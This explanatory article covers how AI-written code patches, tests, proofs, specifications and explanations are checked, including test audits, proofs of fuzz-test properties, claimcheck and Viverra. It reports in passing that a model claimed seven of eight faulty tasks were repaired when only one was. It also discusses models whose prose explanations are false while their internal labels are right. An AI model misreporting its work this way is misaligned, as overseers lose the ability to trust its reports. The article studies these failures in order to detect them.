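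Short programs can have weak tests too. EvalPlus, a 2023 project, expanded HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, to 80 times as many tests. It also extended MBPP, a similar benchmark. According to Yu and colleagues, the added tests showed that the original ones were insufficient. But adding tests works better for short functions than for issues in large projects. If a function's description determines the right output for every input, a tester can generate thousands of inputs and compare the function's outputs with those of a correct solution. An issue often allows several behaviors, so a test that compares a patch with the reference solution may reject a valid alternative.

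All the rates for patches in the table give the share of passing patches that are wrong. The rate that matters in the theory of training on imperfect rewards is the share of wrong patches that pass, which also depends on how many patches fail. Suppose two models each write 1,000 patches, 10 percent of each model's passing patches are wrong, and every failing patch is wrong. If 200 of the weaker model's patches pass, the tests have accepted 20 of its 820 wrong patches, or 2.4 percent. If 800 of the stronger model's patches pass, the tests have accepted 80 of its 280 wrong patches, or 29 percent.

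Passing patches can also have problems that these audits don't count. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They could ask for changes for poor code quality as well as faulty behavior, so a rejection doesn't always mean the patch is wrong.

### Tests written by language models

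Language models can write tests quickly, but many of the tests are faulty. Rajan had a model write tests to reject wrong patches that the original tests had accepted. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference patch. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one passed only if a function did the opposite of what its documentation describes.

Asking another model to review the tests didn't solve the problem. Of the reviewing model's claims that a test would stop a particular wrong patch, 61 could be checked by running the test, and 31 of those were right. In one experiment, the model reported that seven of eight faulty tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Testers can catch these errors by running each new test on the reference patch, where it should pass, and on the wrong patch, where it should fail.

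A test can meet both conditions and still reject other correct patches. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured this with 619 tasks and 82,579 patches written by coding agents. They had 12 combinations of models and agent software write tests for each task, and ran the tests on the original code, the reference patch and all the other patches. The results for three of the combinations show how differently such tests can err:

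| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

Such tests can still help choose among patches. Suppose an agent has written 50 correct and 50 wrong patches. At GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates, its tests would accept about 25 correct patches and at most 6 wrong ones, raising the share of correct patches from one half to about four in five. But the tests would also reject about half of the correct patches, so if they decided rewards in training, a model would receive no reward for many correct answers.

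The last column of the table sets a strict standard, since an average task has 45 correct and 89 wrong patches and misjudging one of them means failing the task. Lu and colleagues also had to define "correct" as passing the benchmark's official tests. They removed tasks whose official tests seemed weak or tied to one implementation, but some disagreements may still come from flaws in the official tests.

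One such disagreement concerns the web server Caddy, which failed to start if its `default_bind` option listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the original code and passed with the reference patch, as it should. But the test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and so accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error if the option was empty, and rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The issue doesn't mention either case. More tests can't determine which verdicts are right until someone decides what Caddy should do in these cases.

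## Is it proved? Verified libraries and their assumptions

A formal proof, unlike a set of passing tests, can cover every permitted input. Until recently, such proofs took experts years, so few programs had one. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

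### From a fuzz test to a theorem

All 123 libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Projects in OSS-Fuzz have *fuzz tests*, short programs that pass an input to the library. A fuzz test for the function `largest` from the first section might look like this:

```python
def fuzz_largest(data):
    xs = list(data)       # bytes, as numbers from 0 to 255
    if xs:
        assert largest(xs) in xs
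```

Claude turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a formal statement about all inputs up to a certain size and wrote a proof of it. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proof. When Claude found a bug, it could patch the library and prove the statement for the repaired version.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms of these theorems, which cover 239 fuzz tests. In plain English, each one reads roughly like this:

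> For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, this compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

"This compiled program" means one fuzz test and the library code it uses, compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors. It has a single thread, so the race conditions described earlier can't arise. The theorem also assumes that the amount of memory is fixed and that Linux behaves as a mathematical model describes.

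No fuzzer could try every input below 64 megabytes, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a bug that Claude found in an image decoder. The bug appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, whereas fuzzers usually work with much smaller inputs.

Each theorem covers only the inputs its fuzz test can generate and the properties the test asserts. The version of `largest` that starts with `best = 0` would pass `fuzz_largest` on every input, because bytes are never negative. A proof of that would be valid, but the function would still return 0 for [-5, -2]. A function that always returns the first element would also pass, because the assertion checks only that the result is in the list.

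### A few weeks and 20 person-years

The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) also gives this figure. РБК-Украина reports that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long.

seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls memory and decides which program runs), is the usual point of comparison. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of verified code per person-year. A typical proof by Claude is three times as long as the whole seL4 proof.

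But the seL4 proof establishes much more, because it shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs show that certain programs don't crash. A library could satisfy all its theorems and still decode every image wrongly. The 123 libraries are also the ones where Claude succeeded, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of other targets for which it has no proof.

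### Why this doesn't contradict Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that decides a semantic property for every program. Claude only had to look for proofs for particular programs, and it was allowed to fail.

Rocq's task is even easier, because it only compares each step of a finished proof with fixed rules and then stops. It doesn't need to find the proof or decide anything about programs in general. If Claude had proposed a wrong proof, Rocq would have rejected it, but that wouldn't have shown that the program was faulty.

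The earlier section on the halting problem mentioned a 744-state machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with Claude's help, in about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean (described in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). That machine therefore never halts, but the proof doesn't provide a general method for deciding whether other machines halt.

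### When the checker has a bug

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects invalid proofs and the model tries again. The argument is strong, and it explains why nobody had to read 180 million lines, but it assumes that the checker is right.

In July 2026, that assumption failed for Lean. Ramana Kumar, a verification expert, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, the claim about the short loop in the section on termination, is false. The proof was meant to establish that some number never reaches 1, without identifying one. While looking into objections, Kumar discovered that the same method could make Lean accept a false statement, and therefore any statement.

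IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) traces the fault to Lean's *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that checks proofs. The kernel skipped a check on certain nested data types. The researcher Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers released a repaired version the same day.

Checking a proof with several kernels helps protect against a bug in any one of them. According to Hindustan Times, programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The experiment with 27 program versions described earlier is a reason not to treat such versions as fully independent, but a false proof would still have to be accepted by every kernel used.

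### Bugs in verified systems

A correct proof can also fail to protect users if the real system differs from the one in the proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that coordinate several computers. The developers had proved these systems correct, but the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

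None of these bugs was in the protocols that the developers had verified, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. Most occurred where verified code meets unverified code, such as the routines that send messages over a network or store data on disk. The proofs relied on false assumptions about how these routines behave. Other bugs were in the specifications and in the verification tools.

A proved design can also differ from the code that people run. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*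 (2026) reports. FlashProve's output can be checked with either of two programs. The Lean proof covers the slow one. The fast one, meant for daily use, has agreed with it on every test so far, though they could still disagree on untested inputs.

The proofs for the 123 libraries avoid one gap of this kind. They apply to the compiled RISC-V machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. But most phones and computers have other processors, which run different machine code compiled from the same source, and the theorems don't cover that code. They also don't cover a program that calls the library from several threads, or a real Linux system that behaves differently from the model.

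Proofs are still useful for finding bugs. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

The specification is the hardest assumption to check, because no prover can tell whether it asks for the right thing. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use sorting as an example. Suppose the request is to sort a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. This function meets it:

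```python
def sort(xs):
    return []
```

Nothing in an empty list is out of order, so a prover will accept the function. The obvious repair is to add another condition, but it takes several attempts to get this right:

| Specification | A wrong function that meets it | Result for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | [] |
| It also has the same length as the input | Return only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
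| Also, every output element occurs in the input | Repeat the first element | [3, 3, 3] |
| Also, every input element occurs in the output | Drop duplicates, then repeat the smallest element to fill the gap | [1, 1, 3] |

A specification works if it requires the output to be in order and to contain every number exactly as often as the input does. Each list then has only one possible output. A person reading the fourth specification could easily think it was complete.

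Such mistakes also occur in published work. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark for verified code whose developers reread their specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the original task.

### Checking a specification against the request

The simplest way to check for such errors is to give a language model the request and the specification and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that including the request biases the model, because a model told that the program should sort tends to read the specification as a description of sorting and may miss what the specification leaves out.

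Their tool, claimcheck, therefore divides the work between two models. The first translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request. The second compares this translation with the request, without seeing the specification.

One of their examples is a function that should remove the front element of an array. Its specification, in the verification language Dafny, contains this condition:

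```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

Here `a` is the input and `c` is the output. The slice runs from position 0 up to, but not including, the last position. For [5, 6, 7], the output must be [5, 6], but the request calls for [6, 7]. The first model correctly described the output as all elements except the last. The second model then rejected the specification because the request was about the first element.

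The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal statement. Some statements were wrong, and others were correct but reworded, for example with a double negation, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The 362 pairs in Dafny concern programs, and all 182 faulty ones among them still pass verification. The rest are competition problems in mathematics, written for the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

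Each score below is the average of the share of correct statements accepted and the share of faulty statements rejected. Accepting every statement would score 50. In the middle column, the single model also received a list of harmless rewordings and typical errors.

| Language | One model sees both texts | The same, with the list | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
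| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |

Another experiment supports hiding the request from the first model. When that model could see it, the share of faulty statements that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

Most of claimcheck's improvement in the averages comes from fewer false rejections. On Lean, it rejected 88.4 percent of the faulty statements, while the single model with the list rejected 95.9 percent, so the single model would be the better choice there for someone who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances. On Dafny, claimcheck was better on both measures, rejecting 94.5 percent of the faulty specifications and accepting 91.7 percent of the correct ones.

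Suppose 250 of 1,000 Dafny specifications are faulty. At these rates, claimcheck would accept about 14 of the faulty specifications and 688 of the correct ones, so about 2 percent of the accepted specifications would be faulty, compared with 25 percent before checking. It would also reject 62 correct ones, which someone would have to review. Real specifications may be harder to judge, since the test used short textbook programs with planted errors.

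The advantage may also disappear as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call with the list scored between 92.2 and 95.6. A version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the specification scored within a point of the single call in every language.

### Who supplies the specification?

Models have become much better at writing verified code when someone else writes the specification. *AlgoVeri* (2026) gave them specifications for 77 classic algorithms and asked for code with a proof. With the same requirements in each language, success rates reached about 40 percent in Dafny, 25 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 8 percent in Lean. Dafny fills in many proof steps automatically, while in Lean the model has to write more of them itself.

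Those results date from early 2026 and already look old. The blog kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents built and proved correct in Lean on their own. Such a proof still needs a specification. For zlib, a natural one is that decompressing a compressed file should give back the original. Most software has no specification that simple, and Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

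An Anthropic experiment suggests how much difference it makes to know the rule a program should follow. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break such a rule, often an unwritten one, and rarely cause a crash. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known bugs of this kind, nine of them in SQLite. In one method, the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct and looked for where the argument failed.

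The model found 8 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out the rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule (Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026)). Supplying the rule also raised the number found by the same model's ordinary code review from 11 to 20. Part of this gain probably comes from knowing where to look, because each supplied rule was one that the bug was known to break. A programmer who writes a specification before anyone has found the bug doesn't have that hint.

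## Is the explanation true? Systems that check written claims about code

Provers and test runners can't take English as input, so a system that checks an explanation of code must first translate it into logical facts, assertions or predictions about a run of the program. Researchers have built systems that use each of these forms, and most of them use a language model for the translation.

### Turning an explanation into logical facts

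The programming language C stores text as a row of characters followed by a zero that marks the end. This loop, shortened from an example in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, searches the text `str` for a character, beginning at position `start`:

```c
for (i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++) {
    if (str[i] == goal) return i;
}
```

Here `len` is the number of characters before the zero. The researchers asked Google's Gemini models whether reading `str[i]` is always safe. In several runs the answer was yes, on the grounds that `i < len` keeps `i` inside the text. This explanation is wrong, but easy to believe because the loop does contain that check. C evaluates the two conditions from left to right, so the loop reads `str[i]` before it compares `i` with `len`. If the text is "cat" and `start` is 10, the first read is outside the text. Putting `i < len` first fixes the loop,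 because C then skips the second condition whenever the first is false.

To catch such errors, the researchers had a language model restate each explanation in a fixed vocabulary of facts, such as "this value flows from here to there" or "this line runs only if that condition is true". Soufflé, a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules, then tested whether the facts supported the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the faulty loop and the repaired one equivalent, but the facts it produced for the two loops differed in which steps depend on which conditions, so Soufflé rejected its answer.

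A larger test concerned uninitialized variables, which a program reads before storing anything in them. To confirm an explanation of such a bug, the rules require a chain: a variable is uninitialized, its value flows to another place, and the program uses it there. For one bug in audio software, the facts included these (with file names shortened):

```
uninitialized("data_", "audio_buffer.cc", 375).
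flow("data_", "audio_buffer.cc", 375,
     "buffer", "stream_encoder.c", 2538).
uses("buffer", "stream_encoder.c", 2538).
```

The researchers ran their agent five times on each of 20 such bugs from Google's internal projects and judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The system confirmed only 18 of these 88, mainly because the model left out facts that the explanation contained. Combining the facts from five attempts raised the number to 36, with at least one confirmed explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs.

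The system confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations, but that is a small sample. Even if the 12 were independent, a checker that confirmed 22 percent of invalid explanations would have a 5 percent chance of confirming none of them.

More importantly, the system never compares the facts with the code. An explanation is correct if its facts are true of the code and support the answer. The researchers check only whether the facts support the answer, and leave checking their truth to future work. If the model invents a `flow` fact, the system uses it like any other. Combining several attempts may increase this risk, because the rules accept any complete chain and extra facts, even false ones, can only help complete one.

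The researchers also tested the system on 20 pairs of programs. The agent wrongly judged whether the programs were equivalent in 8 cases, and the rules caught 6 of these errors. In all six, the agent had called different programs equivalent. The rules returned "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs, and a checker that always gave that answer would have caught the same six. The rules did better than such a checker only on the other three pairs, which they correctly confirmed as equivalent. The rules also rejected three correct answers. In one, a `switch` statement had become an equivalent chain of `if` statements, and the vocabulary of facts was too coarse to show that the two do the same thing.

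### Turning properties into assertions and back into comments

*Viverra* checks a program's assertions against the code. The language model GPT-5.1 takes a request, lists properties in English, writes a C program and adds assertions that should express the properties. Model checkers test the assertions, and GPT-5.1 translates the passing assertions into English comments for the user.

One of the requests is for bubble sort, which goes through an array again and again, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. Here is the main function, translated into Python:

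```python
def bubble_sort(arr):
    n, swaps = len(arr), 0
    for i in range(n - 1):
        swapped = False
        for j in range(n - 1 - i):
            if arr[j] > arr[j + 1]:
                arr[j], arr[j + 1] = arr[j + 1], arr[j]
                swaps += 1
                swapped = True
        if not swapped:
            break
    total_swaps = swaps
    assert total_swaps == swaps                              # a1
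    assert all(arr[k] <= arr[k + 1] for k in range(n - 1))   # a2
    return total_swaps
```

The English properties were that the counter equals the number of swaps and that the array ends up sorted. Assertion a2 expresses the second property. Assertion a1 should express the first, but it only repeats the line above it. If someone deleted `swaps += 1`, the count would always be 0, and a1 would still hold. Viverra reduces this problem by instructing the model to translate each assertion exactly as written. The comment for a1 should therefore state only that two variables are equal.

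### How a bounded model checker tests an assertion

A bounded model checker doesn't run the program on one array after another. It first *unrolls* each loop, replacing it with k copies of its body. It then turns the program into a logical formula, giving a variable a new name each time its value changes. For an array of two elements, x and y, the sorting function makes only one comparison:

- If x > y, then x′ = y and y′ = x.
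- Otherwise, x′ = x and y′ = y.

Assertion a2 fails if x′ > y′. A program called a *solver* searches for starting values that make it fail. In the first case, x′ > y′ would mean y > x, which contradicts x > y. In the second, it would mean x > y, but that case applies only when x ≤ y. No starting values make the assertion fail, so it holds for all 2^64 pairs of 32-bit numbers. If the programmer had written `<` instead of `>` in the comparison, the solver would have found a counterexample, such as x = 1 and y = 2, which the program would change to x = 2 and y = 1.

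The checker also tests whether k copies of a loop are enough. It adds an assertion that always fails at the start of round k + 1, so any loop that can run more than k rounds triggers an error. Viverra uses k = 5, but the request for bubble sort allows arrays of up to 100 elements. A language model therefore lowers the constants that limit the program's loops before the check. For example, it might reduce the maximum array length from 100 to 5.

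Viverra's guarantees apply to this shortened program, so a property that holds for it may fail for the program the user receives. Java's old binary search would pass such a check, because the sum that overflowed on huge arrays stays small on an array of five elements. Viverra tags each comment with the bound, as in `FACT [k=5]`, but the tag doesn't indicate that the checker examined a different version of the program.

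### Facts that depend on other facts

Viverra checks assertions one at a time, taking those in a called function before those that follow the call. If the checker can't confirm an assertion on its own, it tries again assuming that all the earlier assertions are true, which means it ignores every run in which any of them is false.

Suppose the checker confirms assertion A but not assertion B, and confirms assertion C only by assuming both. Since A is proved, C depends only on B. Viverra marks the comment for C as conditional and lists B as its condition. B may be an assertion that the checker has refuted. If B is false in every run, assuming it leaves no runs to check, so the checker will confirm any assertion that comes after it. A reader therefore has to check the conditions before relying on a conditional fact.

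For bubble sort, the checkers confirmed all ten assertions without such assumptions. Across 17 tasks, which included a Sudoku game and a shortest-path search, they confirmed 474 of 514 assertions outright (92 percent) and 5 conditionally. Fourteen of the remaining 35 came from one program that adds numbers in different bases. The researchers attribute these to the tool's imprecise treatment of some operations, which makes them false rejections. Checking times ranged from about 3 seconds for bubble sort to 35 minutes for Sudoku.

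The 92 percent measures how often the checkers could confirm what the model had written. It doesn't measure how much of each request the assertions covered, and assertions as weak as a1 raise the figure while adding little information.

The researchers also tested whether the comments help people, using workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a program and answered one multiple-choice question about it. For each of the ten questions, at least 20 workers saw the comments and at least 20 others did not. Workers who saw the comments were more accurate on eight questions and equally accurate on the other two. On a question about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy was 40 percent without the comments and 100 percent with them.

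However, the researchers based each question on one of the verified facts, so workers could find the answer in a comment. The study shows that people can find and use such facts, but it does not show that the comments help them notice code errors or requirements that no assertion covers.

### Tying explanations to recorded runs

An explanation of a single run is easier to check, because an interpreter can record every step in a *trace*. When `largest` receives [3, 9, 4], the trace shows that `best` starts at 3, becomes 9 and stays at 9.

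In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn such traces into prose. They kept an explanation only if it gave the right final output, which left about 80 million explanations of ordinary Python functions for training. This filter doesn't check the steps described before the output. An explanation with the false claim that `best` goes from 3 to 4 and then to 9 would pass, because the function does return 9.

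Two other methods check intermediate steps. *ExecVerify* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions about a run, such as which line comes next or what value and type a variable has. The model earns reward when its answers match the interpreter's trace. In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) insert print statements into the code and train a model to predict what each one will print.

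Le-Anh and colleagues, whose measurements of weak assertions are described earlier, also trained models to write better ones. A teacher model proposed assertions for programs that passed all their tests. The researchers accepted a set of assertions only if every assertion held on every test run of the correct program and the set rejected at least 90 percent of the relevant broken versions. Programs with accepted assertions became training examples.

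| Source | What is checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maimon and colleagues | The final output | A model with 7 billion parameters predicted 75.5% of outputs on a benchmark of short functions, up from 48.5% |
| *ExecVerify* | The next line, values and types | A 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as 32-billion-parameter models |
| *StepCodeReasoner* | Values at inserted print statements | 82.9% on a benchmark of execution traces, compared with 72.3% for an earlier 7-billion-parameter model |
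| Le-Anh and colleagues | Assertions during test runs | For a 32-billion-parameter model, the score for holding on correct runs rose from 0.63 to 0.81, and the score for rejecting broken versions from 0.26 to 0.68 |

All of these checks cover particular inputs only, so they can refute a claim about every list but can't establish it.

The results also mostly measure how well models predict runs or write assertions. This is not the same as giving true explanations, but it is useful. For example, Maimon and colleagues had a model write several solutions to a programming problem, predict what each would print on the example tests, and submit the one with the most predicted passes. This raised success rates by 2 to 8 percentage points over submitting a single solution.

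Le-Anh and colleagues' largest model improved less on later tasks than on assertion quality. When it judged whether programs were correct, its average accuracy on right and wrong programs rose from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. HoarePrompt, a method that describes the program's state in English instead of in assertions, reached 72.7 percent with the untrained model but processed about 45 times as much text. The model's success rate at repairing a buggy program on the first attempt rose only from 26.1 to 28.3 percent.

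### How often the translation is wrong

If the formal translation of a sentence is weaker than the sentence itself, as with a1, a checker may accept a false claim, and if it is stronger, the checker may reject a true one. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains why no program can simply test for these translation errors. A program can compare two formulas, but the meaning of an English sentence depends on what its writer intended, which only the writer knows.

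Most measurements of translation errors concern specifications or mathematical statements, not explanations of code. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying what AI agents do, reports that over 90 percent of model-written formulas in one widely used logic follow its grammar. But it found no study of open-ended tasks in which the meaning was wrong less than 10 percent of the time. If each claim had an independent 10 percent chance of being mistranslated, a model would correctly translate all the claims in a ten-claim explanation only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10).

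The error rate can be much higher. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on specifications for C programs. It classified only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax as correct. GPT-5.5 wrote valid syntax much more often than the other two models, but only about a third of its valid specifications were classified as correct. Some of the remaining valid specifications may not have been mistranslations, because they included those that were too complex to classify.

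Automatic checks for bad translations of mathematics into code can be wrong, but many of the errors they find are real. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined mathematical statements that seven systems had translated into Lean. A review confirmed 132 of 145 rejected translations as errors. Many of these errors were easy to spot, such as statements that are true whatever the original says, or assumptions that can never hold.

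Reference answers contain such errors too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit of 161 reference specifications in a Lean benchmark. The audit flagged 80 as faulty, including 21 based on a misreading of the English problem description.

A successful proof also does not show that the translation was right. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 errors in the specifications of a test set. Nine of these were found only by human reviewers, and in each case a theorem had already been proved about the wrong statement. The theorem showed that an executable version of the specification agrees with the formal one, which can be true even when both contain the same mistake.

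The back-translation into English that Amster and colleagues use catches many errors but relies on a language model's judgment. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) presents MetaReJ, which tests a model's explanation of a bug without using formal logic. It uses variants of the program, some equivalent to the original and some not. The model explains the bug in each variant and then judges whether that explanation also applies to the original. If the explanation being tested is right, the answer should be "yes" for equivalent variants and "no" for the others. This method avoids translation errors, but the same model writes and judges the explanations.

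### Correct labels next to false prose

Another approach is to look for the right information inside the model instead of checking its sentences. The experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan, introduced at the start, shows how this can mislead. After each prose explanation of a function, their model gave twelve short labels, such as the type of algorithm, the running time and whether the function changes its input. Training required a classifier to predict the correct labels from the model's internal state during the explanation, which raised the classifier's accuracy from 28.6 to 98.6 percent.

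One of the functions was selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element and moves it into place. The model's labels were correct, including a running time that grows with the square of the list's length. But its prose began, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", and gave a running time proportional to the length. The prose gave the right running time in about 18 percent of the examples that the researchers reviewed. Guessing among the three options would have been right 33 percent of the time.

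These models were very small by current standards. The original experiment used a model with a few layers, and a follow-up used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The researchers had also trained the models on explanations deliberately paired with the wrong code, so false explanations were expected. These results therefore don't show how often today's models write false explanations.

The result shows that the classifier can score highly while the prose is false, and that this kind of training doesn't correct the prose. Increasing the weight of the classifier's training signal by a factor of up to 10,000 did not improve the prose. The signal changes the model's internal state but never scores the words the model writes. The classifier also became nearly perfect within the first pass through the training data, so the extra weight then had almost no error to amplify.

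The classifier may also detect what a text claims instead of what is true. In another experiment, the researchers paired correct Lean proofs with explanations of why they fail, and faulty proofs with explanations of why they work. A classifier that used the model's internal state during the explanation matched the explanation every time, even though Lean's check of the proof gave the opposite result.

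Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest using reinforcement learning to reward the model for the claims it writes. A program can score the labels directly by comparing them with the right answers. To score the prose the same way, a system would first have to translate it into claims a program can check.

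## Which claims are cheap to check

Once someone has divided an explanation into claims and translated them, some take milliseconds to check, while others could take years. The section on the halting problem sorted claims by logical form, which determines whether any general procedure can settle them, but not how long that would take. For example, whether a program stops within 10^30 steps is decidable, but a computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 32,000 years to run that many.

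### From the text of a program to its purpose

This table starts with the cheapest kind of claim. The costs come mostly from the cases in the earlier sections.

| Kind of claim | Example | Method | Typical cost | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the text | "It contains one loop" | Parse the code | Milliseconds | Almost none |
| Result on a given input | "On [3, 9, 4] it returns 9" | Run it once | One run | The result may differ in another environment or thread order |
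| "Some input does this", with the input | "It crashes on some list, namely []" | Run it on that input | One run | A wrong example can make a true claim fail |
| All inputs in a small set | "It is right for every 32-bit number" | Try them all | Seconds to hours | Mistakes in the test oracle |
| All runs within a bound | "No assertion fails if each loop runs at most 5 times" | Bounded model checking | Seconds to hours | Faults beyond the bound |
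| All inputs, with an invariant or proof | "It returns the largest element, because..." | Check each step | Seconds to minutes | Wrong specifications, and true claims with incomplete proofs |
| All inputs, thread orders or environments, with nothing supplied | "It never loses an update" | Search for a proof or a counterexample | Minutes to years | Often "unknown" |
| Purpose or quality | "It finds the winning bid" | Ask people or a model | Reviewers' time | Errors in both directions |

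The order is only a rough guide, because a short proof can take less work than a search through a large but finite set of inputs.

It can also be hard to tell which row a claim belongs in. A Java compiler checks declared types before the program runs. In Python, a programmer can declare that `largest` returns a whole number, but the interpreter doesn't enforce this. The declaration is a fact about the text, but "it always returns a whole number" is a claim about every run, and that claim is false if someone passes in a list of words.

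### What a witness saves

Suppose a function takes one 64-bit number and crashes on exactly one value. If a bug report names that value, called a witness, anyone can confirm the crash with a single run. Without the witness, a computer trying a billion values per second would need about 292 years on average to confirm the same claim.

Liao, Xu and colleagues measured both kinds of work in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026). Many compilers use LLVM to rewrite code so that it runs faster, and a rewrite must not change what the code does. Their tool, Trivet, had GPT-5.5 look for a proof that a rewrite is correct and, at the same time, for an input that shows it is wrong. The proof assistant Lean checked the results.

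Refuting a wrong rewrite requires only one input. For 60 wrong rewrites without loops, this took 61 seconds on average, 47 to find the input and 14 to check it. A proof has to cover every input, and producing one that Lean accepted took an average of 684 seconds for 60 correct rewrites without loops. Where the researchers compared costs, a refutation cost about $0.08 and a proof $1.47.

### Checking a loop invariant

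For a claim about all inputs, the most useful thing to supply is often a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. The proof for `largest` used one. This function adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def total(n):
    s, i = 0, 0
    while i < n:
        i = i + 1
        s = s + i
    return s
```

The claim is that for every whole number n from 0 up, it returns n(n + 1)/2. The invariant is

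s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n.

A checker has to confirm three conditions:

1. **The invariant is true at the start.** Both `s` and `i` are 0, so s = i(i + 1)/2, and 0 ≤ n.
2. **Each round keeps it true.** Suppose it is true and the loop continues, so i < n. The round raises `i` to i + 1 and `s` to i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the same formula with the new value of `i`. The new value is still at most n, because the old one was less than n.
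3. **It implies the claim when the loop ends.** The loop ends when i ≥ n. Together with i ≤ n, this means that i = n, so s = n(n + 1)/2.

None of these steps requires running the loop, and the work is the same whether n is 3 or a trillion. The three conditions show that the result is right if the loop ends, and it does end because n − i is a ranking function. The proof assumes integers of unlimited size. With Java's 32-bit integers, the second condition fails, and the sum overflows when n reaches 65,536.

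The difficult part is finding an invariant that meets all three conditions. If we leave out i ≤ n, the rest is still true in every round, but the third condition fails because i ≥ n no longer implies that i = n. A checker would then reject a correct function because its invariant, though true, is too weak.

Language models make this mistake too. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs m times and raises or lowers a variable `a` by 1 each time. The task is to prove that `a` ends between −m and m. GPT-4o correctly related `a` to the loop counter but left out the counter's upper limit.

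When told only that its invariants were insufficient, the model proposed the claim itself, that `a` is between −m and m. This is true in every round, but it fails the second condition. If `a` equals m, the invariant doesn't rule out another round, which could raise `a` to m + 1.

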